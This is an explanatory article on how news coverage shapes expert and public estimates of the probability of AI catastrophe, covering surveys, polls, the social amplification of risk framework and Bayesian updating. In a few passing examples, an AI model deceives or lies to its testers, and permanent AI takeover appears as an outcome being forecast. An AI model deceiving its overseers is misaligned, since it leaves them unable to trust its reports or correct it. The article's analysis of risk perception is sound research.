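# How media attention affects expert and public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

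## What the estimates measure and who gives them

Estimates of the probability of an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe come from three groups. AI researchers give them in surveys of their profession, forecasters give them on prediction websites and in tournaments, and members of the public give them, more loosely, in opinion polls. Catastrophe usually means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, caused by AI. People in the field often call their own estimate their p(doom). No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check the estimates against a record.

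The standard figure for researchers comes from a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. This question had no deadline. Other participants received a version limited to the next 100 years, or a version about catastrophes that result from human inability to control advanced AI.

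Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as forthcoming in October 2025. The 2023 answers remain a common reference point. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers that 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, gave to Grace's question with those of the 1,321 human respondents. The models learned from text that people wrote, so their 10% estimate is hardly an independent opinion.

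Forecasters give a lower figure, though for a different question. Metaculus is a website whose users predict events and are scored for accuracy. As of March 2026, its mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, and AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to the revised text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports panellists' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. That outcome would include an AI-made plague that killed a billion people and left the survivors in charge, which would not count as extinction or permanent disempowerment. It would exclude a permanent AI takeover without deaths, which would count under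 Grace's definition.

The public's estimates are higher. When Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 US adults in late October 2025, 53% said it was very or somewhat likely that AI "will destroy humanity" at some point in the future. That figure is a share of people, so it cannot be compared directly with the researchers' 5%, which is a probability. David Moss, research director at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave a comparable figure, saying that the median American in one of its surveys put the probability of AI leading to extinction at 15%. He described that survey as three years old and expected concern to have risen since.

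Estimates vary widely within each group. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who considers it effectively zero. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Klainerman, reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% for extinction, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Headlines tend to omit such conditions, which can change an estimate substantially. Someone who thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening, and would remove the danger entirely, could say 70%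 on Williams's terms and 35% without them.

Field found that many of the experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, the study of how such a catastrophe might happen. Being able to build a system does not guarantee that someone can forecast its effect on the world. People who have thought hard about the danger are also a select group, since those already worried are more likely to study it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of Grace's question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. Self-selection probably explains much of that, but the paper also lists a change in the wording, a switch from free answers to ranges, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys as possible explanations.

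Some respondents think the question itself is at fault. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in Grace's survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey named no mechanism for extinction and left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Both can be right, because the survey shows that many researchers give an answer above zero, but two people who both answer 5% may have quite different events in mind.

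### Probability, worry and importance

Pollsters ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much they worry about AI, and how important an issue it is to them. Reports of the polls often don't distinguish between the answers. A probability is a judgement of how likely an event is. Worry is a feeling that depends on how bad the event would be and how often it comes to mind. Importance is a ranking, so it depends on which other issues a person is weighing. For example, a parent can know that strangers rarely kidnap children, worry about it every day, and never think of it when voting.

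*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) provides the clearest case of the difference between thinking extinction from AI is likely and treating AI as a top issue. The US online magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, so, allowing for rounding, people who expected AI to end humanity ranked it as a top issue no more often than voters in general.

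The poll doesn't show that voters "don't care," as the headline says. They could choose only two issues, so someone worried about AI may have left it out in favor of something like food prices. Someone who thinks no politician can do anything about extinction has little reason to call it an issue. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs also suggest that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. If so, a dramatic event could move AI up the list of issues without changing people's probability estimates very much. A run of alarming interviews could also do the opposite, raising the estimates without changing AI's rank.

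Yahoo/YouGov's figure was 53% in October 2025 and The Argument's was 27% in June 2026, but the polls do not show that fear fell between those dates, because one sampled all adults and the other registered voters, and they asked different questions. Yahoo/YouGov's question also made it easy to answer "likely". It covered the whole of the future and offered no "not sure" option, although most of the poll's other questions did, so people without an opinion had to pick a side. Only 20% chose "very likely", while 34% chose "somewhat likely" (the total is 53% after rounding).

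"Somewhat likely" seems to mean little more than "I wouldn't rule it out". In the same set of questions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both predictions likely, though the two are very hard to reconcile. AI looks less threatening when respondents compare it with other risks. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll from two months earlier, 1,128 US citizens picked up to three most likely causes of human extinction; 55% picked nuclear war and 16% picked AI.

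Questions about worry raise another difficulty. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, and YouGov reported that nearly half of Americans were concerned.

Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out a month later, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, that respondents can understand that question in more than one way. They may take it to ask how probable human extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million may still tick "very concerned", because human extinction would be very bad and "not at all concerned" sounds as if they would not mind. People answering surveys usually try to guess what the questioner wants to know, and they could easily take this question to be about whether human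 extinction matters. This probably inflates the total, though nobody can tell from the answers by how much.

Elsey and Moss therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately in their own poll of 2,444 US adults, also in April 2023. They estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. They also estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. So one could accurately report from that month's polls either that nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, or that fewer than one in ten thought it at least moderately likely within a decade.

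Despite its ambiguity, the YouGov question can still track change over time. If similar samples answer the same wording year after year, its faults stay roughly constant, so a change in the answers reflects a change in people's thinking. YouGov did repeat the question, and found a larger share of people concerned later in 2025 than in March of that year. But people may have come to think extinction more probable, or they may simply have thought about it more often. The question can't distinguish between these explanations, which limits its use for studying the effect of news.

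Experts may also worry more about risks that get more attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk. They rated the severity and likelihood of the risks in their own area, then chose from the full list the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. The paper suggests that some risks may concern experts more because they are prominent, particularly outside an expert's own field, and that experts may care about things the severity scale leaves out. The difference may also arise because the rankings come from different groups, since everyone chose the top concerns but only specialists in each risk rated its severity.

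### What a subjective probability is

A researcher's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly the researcher believes it will happen. It differs from a frequency, such as the share of houses that burn down in a year, which anyone can count from records. A researcher who says 5% considers catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty. Two people with the same information can give different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

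Subjective probabilities must still be consistent, so an event cannot be given a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. They should also be calibrated over many predictions, which means that about one in twenty of the things a forecaster puts at 5% should happen. Weather forecasters can test their calibration every day.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can barely distinguish between estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose Ann puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and Ben puts it at 10%. If none happens, the evidence favours Ann by only 95 to 90, or about 1.06 to 1. A catastrophe would favour Ben by 2 to 1, but there might be no survivors to make the comparison. If the true rate were 5%, it would take about 180 separate cases of the same kind to favour Ann by 20 to 1, and we can observe only one.

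The inconsistent answers in Grace's surveys show how imprecise these estimates are. In the 2022 round, the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general and 10% for the same outcome from human inability to control AI, even though the second event is a narrower case of the first. Different people answered each question, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. Many respondents give round figures such as 5% or 10%, so if the middle respondent is near the boundary between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%, a few people can double the median.

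The difference between 5% and 10% matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it doubles the expected loss, but a respondent could easily give either figure. Respondents draw on arguments, their impressions of how fast AI is improving, their colleagues' opinions, and whatever they have recently read or watched. News reaches them through all of these. Some of it contains real evidence. According to Field, the release of the chatbot ChatGPT significantly changed how surveyed researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. People who had underrated such systems had good reason to reconsider. Other coverage repeats what its audience already knew, more often and more vividly. How much do estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe follow news coverage, and how much should they?

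## How societies amplify or dampen a risk

Social scientists were studying how news changes people's response to a hazard long before anyone polled the public about AI. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out a widely used framework of the same name to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause great alarm and expense, while others that experts rate as serious attract little interest. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office partly funded the work, and many of the paper's examples are nuclear.

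The main example Kasperson and colleagues give is the accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. They thought the released radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. A risk analysis that counted only deaths, injuries and damaged property would have missed most of these effects.

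A technical assessment usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people is as bad as one certain death. Most people also consider whether they chose the risk, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is, and whether it could kill many people at once. So when the public and experts disagree about how serious a hazard is, they may agree on its probability and differ over which other factors matter.

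Kasperson and colleagues proposed that the response also depends on what happens to information about a hazard as people and institutions pass it on. Social amplification of risk occurs when this process makes the response stronger than the technical assessment would suggest, and social attenuation occurs when it makes the response weaker.

### How information changes on the way

The name comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a message, strengthens some signals, weakens or drops others, and sends on the altered message. Kasperson and colleagues divided the social version into two stages, the transfer of information about the risk and society's response to it. They used the term "amplification stations" for the people and organisations that handle the information, including the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist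 groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each person who hears the news is also a station, because they interpret it before repeating it.

"The Social Amplification of Risk" suggested that a station, meaning a person or group that receives and passes on information about a risk, works through a series of steps. For example, a family living near Three Mile Island might notice one bulletin out of a day's broadcasts, about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor, and take the phrase to mean something like a hydrogen bomb. They judge an explosion likely because they can easily picture it. They decide that no company should be allowed to run such a plant near people's homes, and their neighbours agree. Then they decide to leave, and do so. Each step could also have weakened the signal. For instance, a neighbour who worked at the plant might have talked them out of leaving.

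Information about a risk can be altered before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide (EDB), a fumigant for soil and grain, at a time of intense public concern about chemicals in food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although its staff knew that emissions from leaded petrol also exposed many people to EDB. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

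Kasperson and colleagues named four attributes of information that may affect how strongly people respond to it: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the associations its words carry. They thought heavy coverage could raise alarm whether or not it was accurate, because it draws attention away from other problems and reminds people of earlier accidents. They also doubted that balanced reporting would help much. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

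Public disputes between experts can amplify a risk, because listeners may conclude that nobody really understands the hazard. Dramatic reports can also amplify it, such as the report during the Three Mile Island accident that the hydrogen bubble could explode within two days, blow the head off the reactor and release radioactive material. A word can also carry an image that the speaker never intended, as "dump" does for a waste facility.

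All four attributes are plausible, but for decades researchers did little to test them. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in their restatement, *The social amplification of risk framework*, that nobody had examined the four in depth until a study of disputes over offshore wind farms, published alongside their article. They add that researchers have put more work into measuring media coverage than into finding out how it changes perceptions. A count of alarming headlines is therefore weak evidence that readers were alarmed.

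Social media complicate the original picture, in which newspapers and broadcasters passed information to an audience. Anyone can now broadcast, and a platform's software determines which posts most people see. Kasperson and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which people passed messages about a risk along a chain of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the versions in different chains diverged. Another study they cite found that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another, so the public average could stay the same even when both groups had changed their views.

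### Signal value and secondary effects

In the second stage, people interpret what they have heard. Their values and mental shortcuts influence how they do this, as do the groups they belong to, especially once a hazard becomes a party-political issue. A place or technology can also acquire a stigma that leads people to avoid it. The most important part of this stage for estimates of future danger is an event's signal value, which is what the event seems to reveal about that danger beyond the harm it caused.

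A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, since most people believe they understand how trains go wrong. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that the operators don't understand or control the technology. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues gave examples of events with potentially high signal value, some of which involve no physical harm. If regulators resign on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are concealing the risks. If officials try to reassure the public by announcing that a contaminant in the water supply is very low-risk compared with other risks, people may become more alarmed because they infer that the officials don't care about those who will be harmed.

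Signal value is especially important for AI catastrophe because nobody has seen one. People have to infer the danger from lesser events, such as a chatbot deceiving its testers or a researcher leaving a company in protest. This is often sensible, since a near miss in an unfamiliar system may be the best evidence available, but it is hard to judge how much such an event reveals.

The response to an event has consequences of its own, which other people then respond to. Kasperson and colleagues compared these secondary effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. They can include lost sales, falling house prices, stricter regulation, higher insurance costs and distrust of other technologies. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often to carry out safety checks. Starting and stopping are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor,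 so the extra shutdowns and restarts may have made an accident more likely.

In 1982 someone put cyanide in packets of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and killed seven people. The financial losses spread beyond the drug's maker, Johnson & Johnson. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) cites an estimate that the company's shareholders lost $2.11 billion, while other makers of over-the-counter drugs lost about $4.06 billion between them.

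The effects of a controversy can also spread to technologies that have little in common with the original hazard. In British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, participants repeatedly brought up the controversy over fracking for gas. They recalled that experts had called fracking safe, and this made them less trusting of assurances about carbon dioxide removal.

### Evidence from hazard events

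The group behind the framework tested it on a database of hazard events, mostly from the late 1970s and the 1980s. *The social amplification of risk* (Renn and colleagues, 1992) used 128 of them. An earlier paper on the same events, *Social amplification of risk*, concluded that social processes substantially shape a hazard's impact, but that amplification is systematically related to characteristics of the hazard and the event. If so, public alarm is at least partly predictable from those characteristics.

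Burns and colleagues, working in the same research programme, analysed 108 events in more detail. They chose the events from the *New York Times* index to cover a wide range of hazards, including vaccines, plane crashes, chemical leaks and smoking. A physicist, a chemist and a geographer rated the physical consequences. The researchers counted follow-up news stories, which ranged from none to 2,064 per event. Students at the University of Oregon read a brief summary of each event and rated how dangerous similar events would be in future, how competently those in charge were managing the hazard, and how much they would do themselves to reduce it. A panel of 12 specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics judged each event's political and economic impact.

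The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how much one factor affects another directly and how much it does so through intermediate factors. The number of people and the size of the area an event put at risk, together with its casualties and property damage, accounted for about 45% of the variation in press coverage, so more than half of the variation had other sources.

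The scale of the event, the future danger the students saw in it and how badly they thought the hazard was being managed accounted for 71% of the variation in their willingness to act. The number of casualties mattered little. On a scale from 0 to 8 for willingness to reduce the risk, a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people scored 1.15, while the discovery of EDB in flour and pancake mixes scored 5.08.

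Other things being equal, an event one standard deviation above average for press coverage tended to be 0.32 standard deviations above average for its final impact on society. The figure for public response was 0.50. Casualties and property damage had little direct effect on impact once the model took account of coverage and response.

The estimates also show by which routes the scale of an event affected its impact. To get the size of each route, the researchers multiplied the links along it:

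- through press coverage: 0.35 × 0.32 = 0.11
- through public response: 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22
- through perceived future danger, and from there to public response: 0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.08

These add up to 0.41, and media coverage accounts for roughly a quarter of that. In this model, coverage was an important way that large events led to large social impacts, but people's own interpretation of the events mattered more.

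The study could not show whether coverage makes people see more danger. The students had read only a summary of each event and usually had not followed the original reports, so their ratings could not reflect how much coverage it had received. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this, and thought it had probably led them to overestimate the direct effect of coverage on impact. The specialists on the panel may have added to the overestimate if they remembered heavily reported events as important ones. When the researchers repeated the exercise with new students and a new panel, the broad conclusions held, but many individual estimates changed. The sample also could not include any hazard that the *New York Times* never mentioned, which makes it hard to use for testing a theory of attenuation.

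Better evidence on coverage and perceived risk comes from asking people at different times. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh of attitudes to genetically modified food during a surge of reporting that began with worrying but unpublished research. As coverage rose, people saw more risk and less benefit. When coverage declined, perceived risk appeared to decline too, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. The rise in perceived risk may have been a response to the research as well as to the volume of reporting. The later fall is harder to explain by the research, unless someone had refuted the findings. If views of AI behave similarly, a survey taken during heavy coverage may record a temporary peak in perceived risk.

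Comparing countries is another way to look for the effect of the media. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2022) reviews studies of how the press covered the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The studies found that German and Swiss coverage emphasised the implications for domestic nuclear plants, while French and British coverage concentrated on the tsunami. Germany then brought forward the closure of its reactors.

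The different coverage may have contributed to the different responses, but Germany also had a long history of protest against nuclear power, which would have influenced its journalists as well as its voters. Bearth and Siegrist say the direction of the effect cannot be determined. They add that nuclear power lost acceptance more because people came to see less benefit in it than because they came to see more risk. Politicians had promised that clean and affordable alternatives would be easy to introduce, which made the remaining risk seem pointless.

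### Hidden hazards

Most research on the framework concerns amplification, though attenuation can do at least as much harm. Radon, for example, is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. One of the news reports in Burns and colleagues' database attributed between 5,000 and 20,000 US lung-cancer deaths a year to it, out of about 100,000 from all causes. By comparison, Three Mile Island probably killed nobody. The experts also gave the radon report the highest possible rating for the number of people exposed. Yet in 1988 Kasperson and colleagues listed radon, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt, among the serious, well-documented hazards that drew relatively little public interest.

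Radon lacks almost everything that makes a hazard newsworthy. It has no smell or colour and causes no explosion to film. Its victims die one at a time, often decades after exposure, of a disease that has other causes. Because it occurs naturally, there is usually no company to blame, and the remedy is a chore for the householder. A lack of reporting can't fully explain the public's muted response, though, because newspapers did cover radon. In one report, New York's health commissioner called it a "very significant public health threat". People apparently received the message but did not feel it called for much action.

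Roger Kasperson and Jeanne Kasperson offered a more general explanation in an essay called *Hidden Hazards* (1991). They described five kinds of hazard that tend to escape notice:

- Global elusive hazards build up slowly across many countries, with long delays between cause and effect, so no single event marks their arrival.
- Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values lead people to discount the harm or exaggerate the benefits of what causes it.
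- Marginal hazards fall on people at the edge of society, whom those at the centre seldom see. Pesticide exposure among migrant farm workers would be an example.
- Amplification-driven hazards do most of their damage through secondary effects, which a conventional risk assessment leaves out.
- Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than those institutions can respond.

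AI catastrophe could fit several of these descriptions. A gradual loss of human control would be elusive and would threaten institutions, and the commercial benefits of AI could encourage people to discount the danger. Someone who believes the danger is real could therefore see current public concern as too low, regardless of media coverage. The framework allows for that possibility, which discussions of media hype tend to overlook.

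Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard. It becomes dangerous when people ignore good warnings. In their 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues describe research on the US opioid crisis which found that a muted response to growing signs of harm before 2011 allowed the problem to become a national emergency. It also found that economic incentives, which the framework does not emphasise, were important. Another study in the same collection examined systemic risks, which spread through connected systems such as finance or the climate. People tend to underrate these risks because the effects seem distant, the causes are ambiguous, and they lack trust in the scientific assessments.

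Trust can also weaken a response. Bearth and Siegrist cite a review of research on floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards in which people with more trust in the authorities were less willing to take precautions. They knew about the risk but expected someone else to protect them. In one experiment, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and passed on milder messages.

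### Criticisms of the framework

Calling a response amplified requires a baseline to compare it with. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised this objection as soon as the framework appeared. Rayner argued that the framework treats the expert assessment as correct and society as distorting it. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to head off the objection by writing that there is "no such thing as" true and distorted risk. But they set out to answer why people react so strongly to risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", a question that makes little sense unless the experts' assessment is the baseline.

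One reply is that the baseline may be wrong. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that amplification can correct a technical assessment by bringing it closer to the full consequences of an event. The public response to Three Mile Island reflected consequences that a death count would have left out. On this view, "amplified" describes a difference between two responses without specifying which is mistaken.

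Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett went further and proposed studying amplification as something that people attribute to one another. An industry may accuse campaigners of exaggerating a danger, and the campaigners may accuse the industry of hiding it. Researchers can ask why each side sees the other that way without deciding who is right. This avoids the objection but leaves unanswered a question that many people care about. The opioid researchers met the same limit when they found that they could not use the framework to judge whether society's response had been appropriate.

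Experts do not agree on a probability of AI catastrophe that could serve as a baseline for public estimates. Their own estimates range from effectively zero to 99%, so a public estimate of 15% would count as amplified compared with one expert's estimate and dampened compared with another's. Any test for distortion would have to examine how an estimate changed and whether the news justified the change.

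Bearth and Siegrist argue that the framework can't be tested, because it relies on metaphors and on many interdependent factors. If people become more afraid as coverage increases, that is amplification, and if they stay calm, some other station must have attenuated the signal. In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues accepted that they had a framework and not a theory, but replied that it is still useful for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence, but it concedes the main point. In 1988 they had hoped for a theory that would explain why some risks are amplified more than others, and in 2022 they still listed that as an open question.

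However, some evidence conflicts with at least one of the framework's claims. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, wrote that distrust of institutions plays an important part in amplifying risk. Frewer, Miles and Marsh found that reports about genetically modified food did not affect trust in regulators, and that amplification occurred independently of trust. Bearth and Siegrist suggest that trust matters for some hazards and not others, and that it matters less when people feel able to judge for themselves or do not know who is responsible. If so, Kasperson's claim is too general, but it could still be right about nuclear power.

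The comparison with a radio or stereo can also imply that experts send a clear signal, the public receives a garbled one, and the remedy is to correct the public. Researchers call this the knowledge deficit model, and it is a poor guide when people disagree about values. The framework was not intended to support that model. It counts scientists as amplification stations and recognizes that experts have cultural biases of their own, and the EDB case used to illustrate it shows an agency filtering information before the public had heard anything. Even so, a researcher who starts from a gap between expert and public opinion can easily end up asking only what is wrong with the public.

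Bearth and Siegrist think many specialists hold a "trust deficit model", assuming that the public trusts too little and must learn to trust the right sources. They point to surveys, most of them published between 2017 and 2020, that show no general collapse of trust. For instance, Americans' confidence in scientists had stayed stable while their trust in political institutions had declined. These surveys can't establish how much people trust institutions in 2026, but they are a reason not to assume by default that growing distrust explains alarm.

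Bearth and Siegrist also warn against judging public opinion by what appears online. By one rule of thumb, 1% of users create content, 9% edit or modify it, and 90% only read it. The active minority may hold more extreme views than other users. A researcher who counts posts about AI extinction to gauge public concern could easily be measuring how much that minority posts.

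## When a change caused by news is a distortion

Suppose someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% reads an alarming report and raises their estimate to 10%. The new estimate is not necessarily worse, because the report may have contained evidence. A change is a distortion only if the information in the news does not justify it, and there are three possible benchmarks for judging whether it does.

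The simplest way to tell whether news has distorted an estimate is to compare the estimate with observed frequencies. If people who have read a lot about burglary expect burglars to enter one house in ten this year, and the police record one in a hundred, the readers' estimate is too high. Nobody can make that comparison for human extinction.

Researchers can use correct updating as a benchmark without any record of past catastrophes. They work out how much the content of a report should change an estimate, then compare that with the actual change. However, they have to judge how strong the evidence is, and people can disagree about that.

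Some features of news reveal nothing about the danger, such as how many websites copy the same story. If two groups receive the same information and only such a feature differs, their estimates should be the same on average. Researchers can test this invariance without knowing the true probability, so the test avoids the objection that talk of amplification presupposes a true risk. But passing it does not show that people respond well to news, since someone who ignored all news would also pass.

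### How far a report should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a news report is the probability of receiving it if AI will cause a catastrophe, divided by the probability of receiving it if AI will not. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and then a laboratory announces that one of its models lied to its testers. If such an announcement is twice as likely when AI is going to cause a catastrophe, the odds double from 1:19 to 2:19. The estimate should then rise to about 9.5%, and a rise of that size is not a distortion. If the announcement is equally likely either way, the ratio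 is 1 and the estimate should stay at 5%, however alarming the announcement is.

The ratio is a matter of judgement. A reader who thinks the announcement is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not should move to 5.9%, and one who thinks it is four times as likely should move to 17.4%. Both have updated correctly given their ratios. Anyone who accuses the second reader of overreacting needs to argue for a lower ratio.

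Readers can also get the ratio wrong by forgetting that news organisations report events and rarely report that nothing happened. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants fully corrected for this kind of selection, but many formed beliefs as if the information they could not see did not exist.

The effect of selection can be large. Suppose that a model fails any given safety test with probability 2% if the danger is real and 1% if it is not. A failure on one randomly chosen test has a likelihood ratio of 2, which justifies raising an estimate of 5% to 9.5%. Now suppose that laboratories run 300 tests and journalists write about any failure. The chance of at least one failure is 99.8% if the danger is real and 95.1% if it is not, so a headline reporting a failure has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 and justifies raising the estimate to only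 5.2%. The number of failures out of 300 would be much better evidence, but headlines seldom give it.

### Counting one report several times

The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. If five laboratories made separate announcements, each with a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and an estimate of 5% should rise to about 63%. But if five newspapers carry one laboratory's announcement, the ratio is still about 2, and the estimate should rise only to about 9.5%. A reader who treats the five articles as five announcements ends up more than 50 percentage points too high, even though every article is accurate.

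Mistaking copies for independent evidence is called correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it with a task that has a known right answer. Participants in Bonn estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate that was right on average but could be far off. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with that of one other computer. Computer A stood for a press agency whose copy several newspapers use.

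In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original numbers, because they knew that A's estimate was 12 and that each of the other figures was the average of 12 and an original estimate. Someone who simply averaged the four figures they saw would answer 9.88, because A's estimate would count too heavily. In the 2013 version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann reported that the median answer in this round was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. The true number happened to be 10, so the distortion moved the second group's median closer to the truth.

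Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant over ten rounds, from 0 for handling the overlap correctly to 1 for ignoring it completely. In the published study, with 47 people per group, the median score was 0.68 for those who saw the overlapping reports and 0.05 for the others. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed the medians (0.65 and 0.02). In a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0.00, so the mistake was avoidable. Participants also differed a lot. When the researchers fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to 0 and the rest were at around 0.8.

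Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 version also included a more natural test than guessing the contents of a container. They asked 284 people to predict Germany's economic growth in 2012. Some read an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read about one institute's earlier forecast of 1.3%. That institute had taken part in the joint forecast, so its view was already included. The median prediction was 0.82% among people who read one article and about 1.1% among those who read both. Telling readers that the institute had contributed to the joint forecast did not help them correct for the overlap. This fits poorly with the published study's finding that drawing attention to the overlap has large effects. It suggests that a short note at the end of an article may not be enough to prevent double counting.

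Pooling many people's answers may not remove the error caused by correlation neglect, the tendency to treat repeated information as independent evidence. When 288 participants traded assets whose value depended on estimation tasks, market prices overshot in the direction that correlation neglect predicts. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but people who have read copies of one story will tend to err in the same direction.

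People make the same mistake when they judge how widely experts or other sources agree. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when its apparent support came from one repeated source as when it came from independent sources. According to RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, a later study found that people gave more weight to a true consensus when they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered their evidence separately.

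Invariance also applies to false information, since a report should have no effect on beliefs once it is retracted. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) compared false statistics with false stories in online experiments that paid participants for accuracy. The false statistics had little or no effect on beliefs, but the false stories still had a substantial effect.

Most people would probably not raise their estimate as far as 63%. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people who receive several independent signals give too little weight to how many there are. A reader who mistakes five copies for five announcements may therefore multiply the odds by much less than 32. If the reader gave each of the four extra copies two-thirds of the weight of a fresh announcement, for example,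 the estimate would be about 40%, which is still about four times the correct figure.

### A test for a series of estimates

Experiments on repetition work because the researcher controls the information. Outside the laboratory, people receive a mixture of reports with unknown likelihood ratios. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only people's estimates.

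The test relies on the fact that a person who updates correctly cannot expect to become more worried. Someone who is sure that next month's news will raise their estimate from 5% to 10% should already be at 10%. So today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is.

Augenblick and Rabin define the uncertainty of an estimate p as p(1−p), which is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. If someone updates correctly, their expected movement over any period equals their expected reduction in uncertainty. So people should change their estimates a lot only if, on average, they end up much more certain.

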